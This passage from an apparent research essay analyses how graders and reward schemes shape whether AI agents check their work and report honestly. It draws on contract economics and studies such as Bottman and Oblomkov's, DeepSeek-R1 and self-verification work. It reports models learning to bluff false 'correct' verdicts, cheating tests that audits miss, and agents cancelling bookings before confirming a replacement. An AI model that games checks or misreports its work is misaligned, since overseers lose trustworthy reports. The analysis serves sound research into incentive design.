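*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the closest published test of this model. In one of its tasks, a language model had to decide whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, whether or not the function was correct. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the language model supplied an input on which the function failed. When a function was buggy, the language model was therefore certain to be rewarded for a false answer, but was rewarded for the honest one only if it could prove the bug.

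Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would survive if the reward for a proven answer, multiplied by the model's success rate at proving it, exceeded the guaranteed reward for bluffing. With c, v and h at zero, the checking model gives the same rule, which is that honest checking is worthwhile if the chance of repair, r, exceeds the average reward for a false claim, u. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on both sides of this threshold in seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with a collapse in honesty, defined as honest answers in at most 20% of the cases that called for them.

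Honesty sometimes survived in runs slightly below the threshold too, because the models got better at proving their answers. On one set of logic puzzles, the average reward for an honest attempt started at 95% of the average for a bluff. All four runs became less honest at first and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest, as the success rate rose from 77% to about 87%. Four control runs had the same starting average but rewarded honest answers at random, whether or not the proof was valid, and honesty collapsed in all of them. It also collapsed in runs with the real checker when honest attempts earned only 80% of the bluff's reward, because those attempts disappeared before the model could get better at them.

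Repair skill could work the same way in an agent. An agent that keeps testing its work may get better at fixing what it finds, until honest checking earns more reward than skipping it under a grader that at first penalized it. An agent that stops testing early never gets that practice. The order of training matters for the same reason. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model to produce valid proofs, and it stayed at least 67% honest at a payoff where the untrained version fell to 4–15%.

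Increasing the reward for the honest answer did not always help. When attempts to prove a bug initially received three times the average reward of the bluff, with failed attempts included, both code models began to call correct programs buggy. After 100 steps they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%. These models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from one or two runs.

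### How group scoring magnifies small differences

When Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by the group's standard deviation, it largely removes the size of the differences between rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, 2026). *GradAlign* (2026) points out that with only two attempts in a group, the advantages depend only on which attempt scored higher.

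Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny penalty for checking into a strong incentive against it, even under hidden tests. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy task succeed, but 8 include a check that lowers the reward by 0.01. The unchecked attempts get a reward of 1 and the checked ones get 0.99. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the checked attempts had failed. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same distortion for rewards that shrink slightly as reasoning gets longer, and avoids it by leaving out the division.

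Now let 70% of tasks be easy in this way. On the remaining 30%, unchecked work always fails, and a check leads to a successful repair 30% of the time. Checking raises the expected reward by 0.08, as before. Without the division, checked attempts have an average advantage of +0.04, so training reinforces checking. With the division, their average advantage is about +0.33 on hard tasks and −1 on easy ones, or −0.60 overall, so training discourages checking even though it raises the expected reward. This reversal depends on the sharp split between easy and hard tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same 70% chance of being right, most groups would contain both successes and failures, and the average advantage of checking would stay positive.

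The same thing can happen when every attempt fails. Small extra terms in the reward then decide which failure training reinforces, a result Yu (2026) calls phantom advantages in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*. Training collapsed at all three positive weights Yu tested for one such term, though two other kinds of term caused no collapse within 40 steps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that the division also does harm when a judge's scores are noisy and close together.

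Leaving out the division may make a small reward too weak to learn from. In *GDPO* (2026), a model trained without the division to use tools never learned the required output format, while one trained as usual got the format right 76% of the time. A model could likewise fail to learn from a small bonus for checking. The division also doesn't always favour the unchecked answer. Bottman and Oblomkov left it out of their main experiments, but calculate that in one of their settings it would have lowered the reward needed for honesty to survive.

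The division also limits how far a larger penalty can make up for a low catch rate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained models with a test that the models could fool and a reliable audit that covered only some of the attempts that passed. In a group of 16, no attempt's advantage can fall below −3.75, so beyond a certain point a larger penalty has almost no further effect. One of their examples has four attempts that fooled the test and four that failed it. Without audits, the push towards fooling the test was +0.468. Auditing every pass and penalising each cheat changed it to −0.468. Auditing 28% of passes, with the penalty scaled up to compensate, left it at +0.016.

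The choice of attempts to audit mattered too. Catching a cheat helps training most when few other attempts in its group have passed, because an undetected cheat would then receive a large advantage. In programming problems, Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first, and cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps. When they chose groups at random, with the same penalty and the same share of passes audited, 36–52% of attempts were still cheats late in training.

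## Contracts that pay for finding things out

Grading an agent that can check its own work resembles a problem economists have studied since the 1980s. A client hires an expert to find something out but cannot watch the expert work, so the pay has to make the expert both investigate and report the result honestly. This is a form of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent, here the expert) whose interests differ.

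### Paying an expert to investigate and report

Suppose a client hires a surveyor to say whether a building site is sound, as 70% of such sites are. Investigating gives a certain answer and costs the surveyor 3, but the client cannot see whether the surveyor has done it. A flat fee gives the surveyor no reason to investigate. If the truth comes out later, the client can instead pay a bonus for a correct report. A surveyor who says "sound" without investigating is right 70% of the time. Investigating therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 10 to cover the cost of 3.

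The client can get the same investigation for less by paying 10 for a correct "unsound" and only 4.29 for a correct "sound". The surveyor then earns 3 on average from either guess, or from investigating after subtracting its cost, and the client's expected payment falls from 10 to 6. The client has to pay more for the rarer finding because a surveyor who says "sound" without looking gives up the chance of that bonus. A correctness reward of 1 for working software and 0 for everything else gives an AI agent nothing for correctly reporting faults, so an agent that could not repair them would gain nothing by looking for them.

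Demski and Sappington (1987) developed an early and influential model of this problem in *Delegated Expertise*. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes the expert in their model as choosing among a finite number of signal structures, or ways of investigating that differ in what they can reveal. The contract must both motivate the investigation and ensure a truthful report, a double role that Szalay (2008), in *Contracts with endogenous information*, traces to their paper. Demski and Sappington found that these two tasks interfere with each other, because pay that motivates an expert to investigate can also give the expert a stake in the decision that follows.

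The surveyor's bonuses have this effect. Suppose an inconclusive investigation leaves the surveyor 60% confident that the site is sound. Reporting "sound" earns 2.57 on average and reporting "unsound" earns 4, so the surveyor condemns a site that is probably fine. A client may choose to accept such distortions. Malcomson's *Principal and Expert Agent* (2009) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the principal to gain by moving decisions away from the efficient ones. One reason, according to the working paper *Principal and expert agent* (2004), is that a distorted decision can reduce the risk that a risk-averse expert bears.

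How much a contract can achieve depends mainly on what the client learns afterwards. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) shows that if pay can depend on the true state, the client can induce any feasible investigation and an honest report of it. If the expert is risk-neutral and penalties can be large enough, this costs no more than if the client could watch the investigation. In the surveyor's case, subtracting 3 from every payment, including the zero for a wrong report, lowers the expected payment to 3, which is the cost of the investigation.

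Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" if the expert is the client's only source of information about the state, because the expert will send whichever report pays most, whatever an investigation would have shown. Clients with some evidence of their own can do better, as when baseball clubs pay scouts a bonus if a recommended player makes a team. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) finds that, roughly, a client can motivate an investigation only if the client's own information makes it possible to reward the right improvements in knowledge. A grader that sees only screenshots of a game could not reward an agent for discovering that the controls do not respond.

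Hidden tests are the closest equivalent in AI training to pay that depends on the true state. A judge that sees only the agent's final message is in the hopeless position. Many graders fall between these cases. Some have an advantage over the surveyor's client because they can read the transcript and see whether the agent ran a test, but they may still not be able to tell how much effort went into the test.

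The surveyor reads the contract, works out that guessing is a bad idea and investigates, perhaps for the first time, so a fine can deter false reports even if nobody ever pays it. Training, by contrast, can only reinforce or discourage what a model already does in some attempts, so a fine that no attempt incurs has no effect. However, an AI agent in training cannot refuse the contract or go bankrupt, so the limits on penalties that make human experts expensive do not apply in the same way.

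### Removing the safe option

Clients can also encourage investigation by restricting what the expert may decide. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) considers a client and an expert who agree about which decision is best in each situation. They disagree only about how much effort to spend finding out which situation they are in, because the expert alone does that work.

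His introductory example has three states and three actions, arranged in order, and each action is right for one state. Each party loses 4 if the action is one step away from the right one, and 16 if it is two steps away. The middle state has a probability of 1/4 and the outer states 3/8 each. An expert who does not know the state picks the middle action, which is never more than one step away from the right one. The table gives the expert's expected payoff before subtracting the cost of investigating.

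| | All three actions allowed | Middle action banned |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without investigating | −3 | −7 |
| Investigates, then decides | 0 | −1 |
| Gain from investigating | 3 | 6 |

The ban always hurts an uninformed expert, who would otherwise choose the middle action every time, but it hurts an informed expert only when the middle state occurs. The gain from investigating therefore doubles. If investigating costs between 3 and 6, the ban leads the expert to investigate. This makes the two parties better off in total when the cost is below 4. Above 4, the cost of investigating plus the loss from occasional wrong actions exceeds the benefit.

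In Szalay's full model, which has a continuous range of decisions, the best restriction removes an interval centred on the decision the expert would make without investigating, and leaves the extremes available. In one worked case, the interval covers about 4.5% of the possible decisions when all states are equally likely, and about 17% when almost all the probability lies at the two ends. Restrictions do not help with an expert who cares very little about the decision, because the loss from inducing extra effort would outweigh the gain, or with one who cares so much that no inducement is needed. If the expert responds to money, a fine on the middle decisions can replace the ban. Ball and Gao, in *Benefiting from bias*, find a similar gap around the decision the expert initially favours when the expert's preferences differ from the principal's.

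An AI agent's safe option might be to hand in its work with the note "not tested". Suppose a grader always knows whether the work is right, and gives the agent 1 point for a correct verdict on it, −1 for a wrong verdict and 0.5 for the note. An agent whose work is right 70% of the time would average 0.4 points by claiming that it works, so it writes the note instead. A perfect test would let the agent always score 1, a gain of 0.5 over the note. If the note weren't an option, the gain from testing would be 0.6.

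Banning the note encourages testing only if wrong verdicts greatly reduce the agent's reward. If the grader recognises only 20% of wrong verdicts, an unchecked claim that the work is right earns 0.88 on average. The agent would then make that claim even if the note were allowed, so the ban would not lead it to test. A ban would also remove the only honest answer when no test is possible. Szalay's judges face a similar constraint, since they must acquit or convict even when the evidence is inconclusive, but the legal default in such cases is to acquit.

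### Testing under a duty to disclose

Honesty requirements can also discourage investigation. If an expert must disclose every result, the only way to avoid disclosing a bad one is not to obtain it. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) studies sellers who can test their products before selling them. It concludes that sellers will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory.

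To see why, suppose products are equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100, testing is free, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the law requires sellers to disclose any test result, buyers can conclude that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay 50. A seller who tests also gets 50 on average. Testing therefore brings no gain, and sellers won't test if it costs anything or if they dislike risk at all.

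If the duty were removed and buyers still paid 50 to silent sellers, every seller would test, disclose a result of 100 and otherwise say nothing, earning 66.7 on average. Buyers would realise that silence now means 0 or 50 and lower their price to 25. Sellers with a result of 50 would then disclose it too, so only sellers of worthless products would stay silent, and the price for silence would fall to 0. Economists call this process unravelling. Sceptical buyers make it costly not to test, even though no law requires anything of the seller.

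Unravelling stops early if some sellers have a good excuse for silence. Suppose half of them cannot test at a reasonable cost. Buyers then pay 37.5 for a product with no disclosed result, which is the average value of the untested products and the worthless tested ones. A seller who can test expects 62.5 with the test and 37.5 without it, so the test is worth 25, compared with nothing under a duty to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this situation for firms that can investigate the dangers of their products. In its model, information keeps some value under a duty because a firm can adjust its price to the risk, but firms still acquire less of it than when they may withhold bad news. Either rule can be better for society, because a duty reveals more of what firms know but leads them to find out less, including less of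 the good news they would have published.

More testing is not always desirable. In the example, a seller would pay up to 25 for a test whose only effect might be to change the price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. He concludes that the incentive to acquire information is socially excessive when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that under such a requirement a seller investigates exactly when doing so is efficient, provided that seller and buyer start with the same information. An AI agent gains information that can raise value when it finds a fault it can repair. A duty to report honestly need not discourage the agent from looking for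 such faults if the grader rewards the repaired work more highly.

Sellers often know more than buyers from the start. Bar-Gill and Porat describe an owner who suspects that there is water beneath her house. Under a duty to disclose, she may avoid hiring a surveyor so that buyers assume her house is average, even if a survey would allow someone to fix the problem. An AI agent with signs that its code is fragile would be in her position if its grader gave the same reward for every unchecked claim. The agents with the most reason to test their code would then have the most reward to lose by testing it.

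A grader can counter this by scoring an unchecked completion claim below the average value of unchecked work. In the product example, if a seller who stayed silent received 20 instead of 50, testing would be worth 30 even with a duty to disclose. Buyers in a market could not keep the price that low, because they would know that untested products are worth 50 on average and would compete for them. A developer who sets a grader's rules faces no such competition. In the checking model, deducting 0.2 for unchecked claims was enough to make honest checking worthwhile.

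Developers have to build scepticism into a grader, though. Buyers lower their price once they understand why sellers are silent, and sellers anticipate this. A fixed reward model keeps accepting the same unsupported claims, even after the agent's behaviour has changed and those claims have become less reliable, unless its developers notice and retrain it.

The evidence has to be trustworthy. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms can reveal their results credibly, for instance through a reputable independent body, and that the state can determine, at least sometimes, whether a firm has the information it should disclose. A transcript that records the actual output of each test can meet both conditions, but an agent's summary of its tests cannot. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a right to remain silent gives little protection if the buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?"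 and the law requires a truthful answer. A complete transcript already shows a grader whether the agent investigated and what it found.

Requiring a test would avoid the problem of silence, but someone has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models sellers who choose the test themselves. In that model, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and a planner can improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. An AI agent that earns extra reward for reporting a passed test has a similar reason to choose an easy test.

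Bar-Gill and Porat also propose requiring disclosure only after the contract is made. This encourages more investigation than a duty to disclose beforehand, because bad news can no longer lower the price, and the buyer still gets the information. The separate honesty reports in OpenAI's word-count experiment work similarly. The model gave its main answer first, and a judge then rewarded the report only for honesty.

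### Scoring rules that reward precision

A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probability they state and what then happens. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster can maximise their expected score only by stating exactly what they believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the quadratic and logarithmic rules as examples. If both are scaled so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% scores 1, the quadratic score is 1 − 4(1 − q)² and the logarithmic score is 1 + log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred.

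Under both rules, experts do best by reporting honestly, but the rules differ in how strongly they encourage research. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied this difference in 2021, in work that became a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). In their model, an expert has to forecast whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it as often as they like today, at a fixed cost per flip.

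Suppose the expert initially considers every possible bias equally likely. If the first flip lands heads, the expert's probability of heads tomorrow becomes 2/3. The table shows how much some of the flips add to the expected score.

| Flip | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.111 | 0.082 |
| Second | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| Tenth, after nine heads | 0.0023 | 0.0042 |

When each flip costs 0.05, the expert flips twice under the quadratic rule and once under the logarithmic rule. Both forecasts are honest, but the forecast's average squared error against the coin's true bias is 0.042 after two flips and 0.056 after one. The logarithmic rule pays more for research than the quadratic rule does when the expert is already nearly certain. If a flip cost 0.003, an expert who had seen nine heads in a row would find the next flip worthwhile under the logarithmic rule but not under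 the quadratic one.

The reason is the shape of the expected score. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of their belief, like the value function in the proof of Good's theorem, so free information never lowers it. How much a flip adds depends on how sharply the function curves around the forecaster's current belief. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg defined an "incentivization index" for each rule and proved that it measures the expected error of the forecast when the forecaster chooses the number of flips that pays best. They also found the proper rule with the lowest index.

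A grader could apply such a rule to an agent's stated probability that its work is right. Under the scaled quadratic rule, an agent that is 70% confident expects a score of 0.16 if it says so. If it first runs a perfect test, it can report the result with certainty and score 1, whether the work passes or fails. However, the agent could also score 1 by deliberately producing broken work and saying so. The grader would therefore have to reward the work itself as well as the forecast, and would still need to find out whether the work was right.

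### Scoring guesses and abstentions

Most tests of language models ask for an answer without a probability, so right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing over saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose changing how established benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for hallucination, because the established ones dominate the leaderboards developers use to compare models.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 70% confident should abstain.

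The argument covers whether a model should answer at a given level of confidence. An agent with tools can also look for the answer first, and extending the arithmetic shows that the same penalties make looking more valuable too. The table is for a model that is 70% confident and would always find the right answer by looking. It leaves out the effort of looking.

| Scoring | Answer now | Abstain | Look first | Gain from looking |
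|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer earns 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Threshold 50%, wrong answer loses 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Threshold 75%, wrong answer loses 3 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer loses 3, abstaining earns 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how rewarding abstention can undo part of the benefit. Abstaining is then a safe option, like the middle action in Szalay's example, and an agent that can get half a point for admitting it doesn't know the answer has less reason to find out. This all assumes the grader can recognise a wrong answer, as it usually can on a benchmark with known answers.

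The *TruthRL* results support the part of the argument about abstention. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about agents that can gather information before they act. It introduces 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with tools. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

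Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models available by May 2026, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50%. Liu and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the reward or state confidence thresholds, so their results do not establish whether right-or-wrong scoring caused the failures. But 97 of the pairs test what the scoring argument leaves out, because the agent can discover the reason to stop only by using its tools. Some agents acted first and recognised the problem afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the existing reservation, then found no suitable replacement and told the user that the rebooking had failed.

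## Reasoning models that learn to check under correctness rewards

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are the strongest evidence against a general claim that reinforcement learning discourages checking. Developers train many of them on mathematics and programming problems with a correctness reward, and one widely discussed model re-examined its work more and more as this training went on.

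### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek announced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. The company trained it by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside set markers. The prompt included an instruction to think before answering, but no advice on how to think.

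According to a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The published excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it does not show whether starting again helped.

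Word counts are a rough measure of checking. The list includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses, and longer responses tend to contain more of every word. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the late surge in "wait".

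### Whether the behaviour was new

Other researchers soon asked whether reinforcement learning had created this behaviour or brought out something the base model could already do. DeepSeek's account partly supports the second view. DeepSeek reports that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and that some web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

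Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with a correctness reward and tracked how often it used the words "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. However, the model already used "recheck" before training, and neither that word nor the other signs of reflection became much more common. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small to develop the behaviour quickly, or may have been trained on too many short worked solutions.

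Yeo and colleagues also searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use for pre-training, for phrases typical of an "aha moment". Many of the matches came from discussion forums, where people try several approaches and correct errors. They hypothesise that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to recombine skills it already learned from text like this.

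Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested a similar idea by changing a model's habits before reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with low scores and received the same training. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did.

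Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of Countdown reasoning that contained these habits. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30–35%, so length alone did not explain the improvement.

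The argument about graders depends more on how the reward affects checking than on where the checking came from. Some of the examples combined four habits: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two became rarer. The original Llama model rarely checked, so there was little checking for the same reward to reinforce.

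The experiment also suggests that word counts can miss some checking. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found one that worked. Gandhi and colleagues call this implicit checking, but a count of checking words would fall. The flat word counts in the experiment by Yeo and colleagues could hide a similar change.

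### Why a correctness reward favours checking

A correctness reward gives nothing for a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by finding an error before it submits and can get the full reward by fixing it. The grader does not score the reasoning, so there is no separate penalty when a check finds an error.

In the checking model, this means that the average reward for a false claim (u) and the visible-failure penalty (v) are both zero. If failure reports also earn nothing, the value of a perfect check is

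(1 − p)r − c,

for honest and hiding agents alike. As before, p is the probability that the answer is right, r the probability of repairing an error and c the cost of the check.

An experiment by Yeo and colleagues suggests that models respond to incentives of this kind. When they lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones, the model reasoned for longer before answering. They call this "trained risk aversion", because the ratio of the two rewards determines how confident the model has to be before stopping to answer is the better choice. Kalai and colleagues used the same arithmetic for the confidence thresholds they proposed for benchmarks.

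Longer reasoning is not always more careful, though. Yeo and colleagues also used a reward that penalised wrong answers less when the reasoning was longer. After enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A separate penalty for repetition reduced the problem.

### How often a second look changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often re-examining an answer changes it. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the next.

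More than 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also re-examined their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where there were more errors to find.

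Most checks of mostly correct work should confirm it, so these figures do not prove that the checks were poor. The number of wrong answers the checks corrected is more informative. Kang and colleagues interrupted one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it reached its first answer. Its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and it used 30% fewer tokens. About 19% of these first answers were wrong, so continuing corrected roughly a fifth of those errors, net of any right answers it made wrong.

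If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the extra reasoning raised the average reward by about 0.038 per problem. That gain favours checking when the reward doesn't penalize length, but a modest length penalty could cancel it.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In both, nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers:

| Model size | Gain from better first answers | Gain from later re-examination |
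|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| 32 billion parameters | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

This weakens the idea that reinforcement learning made these models better at correcting finished answers. It leaves open whether they became better at checking in general, because the method counts only what happens after a complete answer appears. If a model catches a slip halfway through a calculation, that shows up only as a better first answer. Both models had also already been trained on long worked solutions written by other reasoning models, so they may have learned to re-examine their work before reinforcement learning began.

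Models did not learn error correction from imitation either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions to about 6,000 problems and varied the share of solutions that reached a wrong answer and then corrected it on re-examination, from none to all. The resulting models were about equally accurate, and those trained on more corrections were no better at correcting their own wrong answers.

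The way training assigns credit may help explain why models produce so many checks that change nothing. When every token in a successful attempt gets equal credit, a closing "let me verify" gets as much as the step that solved the problem. Such a phrase can therefore become more common if it tends to appear in successful attempts, whether or not it helped.

### Learning to solve and learning to verify

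A useful check requires the ability to tell right work from wrong. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acquires this ability by learning to solve problems. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Instruct at each of three sizes on mathematics for 1,000 steps. One copy earned rewards for solving problems, and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. Each batch for the second copy contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

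Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, ran a related experiment with base models from the same family. They were trying to correct what they call superficial self-reflection, in which a model appears to review its work but does not reliably find its errors. In one example, a model trained only to solve problems was asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. It answered 222 instead of 2220. It then verified that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, but never checked whether it ends in zero, as every multiple of 30 must.

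Their method, RISE, trains solving and verifying together. The model first solves a batch of problems. It then predicts the scores the grader gave some of its own solutions and earns a reward for each correct prediction. The table shows how accurately the models in both experiments judged solutions. Chen and colleagues tested their models on another model's solutions, while Liu and colleagues tested each model on its own.

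| Experiment and model size | Before training | Trained only to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3 billion | 25.3% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
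| Liu and colleagues, 7 billion | 50.5% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems does not make a model correspondingly better at verifying solutions. Their largest model fits this conclusion poorly, since training it to solve improved its verification almost as much as training it to verify did. Across the two experiments, training to verify always raised verification accuracy, while training to solve raised it in four cases and lowered it in two, with no consistent relation to model size.

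The figures from Liu and colleagues need careful interpretation because each model judged its own solutions. A model that approved all of them would have a judging accuracy equal to its solve rate. After training only to solve, the three models solved 24.0%, 32.5% and 41.7% of problems on average, and their judging accuracy was only 3 to 5 percentage points higher. We would expect this if they approved nearly everything they wrote, but the averages alone cannot prove that they did.

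The high scores for RISE have a similar weakness. The smallest RISE model solved 24.4% of problems, so it could have scored up to 75.6% on verification by rejecting every solution, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. On MATH-500, however, it solved 54.6% of problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, which is better than it could have done by approving or rejecting them all. The largest model also clearly beat both of these strategies on average. Training to verify therefore produced some real judgement, but less than the averages in the table suggest.

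Chen and colleagues tested error correction more directly. They had another language model insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the trained models to continue. The copy trained to solve problems recovered only slightly more often than the untrained model, while the copy trained to verify recovered much more often. This test is closer to what an agent must do when it has made an error and can still fix it.

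Learning to verify also helped the models solve problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the copies of the three models trained only to verify solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained only to solve. The copies trained to verify also wrote much less text. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart, so better judgement did not require more visible checking. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. For RISE, the gains in solving were smaller, between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points over training only to solve.

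Both experiments tested only mathematics and used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may learn to judge their work in ways these did not. Both also needed a known answer to every training problem to reward correct judgements. A developer whose grader cannot recognise faulty work could not use it to train verification this way, because the grader would reward the model for approving the faults it misses.

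### From answer keys to agents

Together, these experiments support the prediction that training should favour checks that repair errors if the grader reliably detects wrong answers and the checks use few resources. They provide much weaker evidence about agents that build software. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long, and its model could not use tools. One coding solution that DeepSeek published as an example of its fine-tuning data includes the line "Let me test this logic", but the test consists of reading the program and predicting its output. Starting a program and trying to use it takes an agent longer than reading it, but may reveal failures that reading would not.

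The same reasoning should apply to a coding agent graded by hidden tests, as long as the tests cover the faults the agent could find. Tests that reliably grade only part of the work can encourage the agent to check that part and leave the rest unchecked. Suppose the hidden tests for the game maker check that levels load and characters appear, but not that characters can move. The agent would have a reason to check whether levels load, but if it played a level and found that the controls did not work, it would gain no reward by repairing them.

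These experiments provide little evidence about whether models keep checking their work when no reliable test exists. DeepSeek reports that when it used a reward model trained to judge helpfulness, the trained model's reward kept rising while its results on competitive programming problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training. It did not report whether the model also checked its work less often.

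## Agents that answer before they have enough evidence

A model can check its answer to a mathematics problem by thinking further, but other agents have to act to get the information they need, which may be under a cup, in an unopened file or on another screen. At every turn they choose between gathering more evidence and answering. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* tests whether a correctness reward teaches agents to make this choice well. The grader in its training tasks is a simulator that has access to the hidden answer and never accepts a wrong one, so the argument about lenient graders gives no reason to expect agents to stop looking.

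### Answering while several answers remain

In one task, a simulator hides a red cylinder under one of four cups. The agent can lift one cup per turn and ends the game by naming a cup. If it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, and lifting either one would show which.

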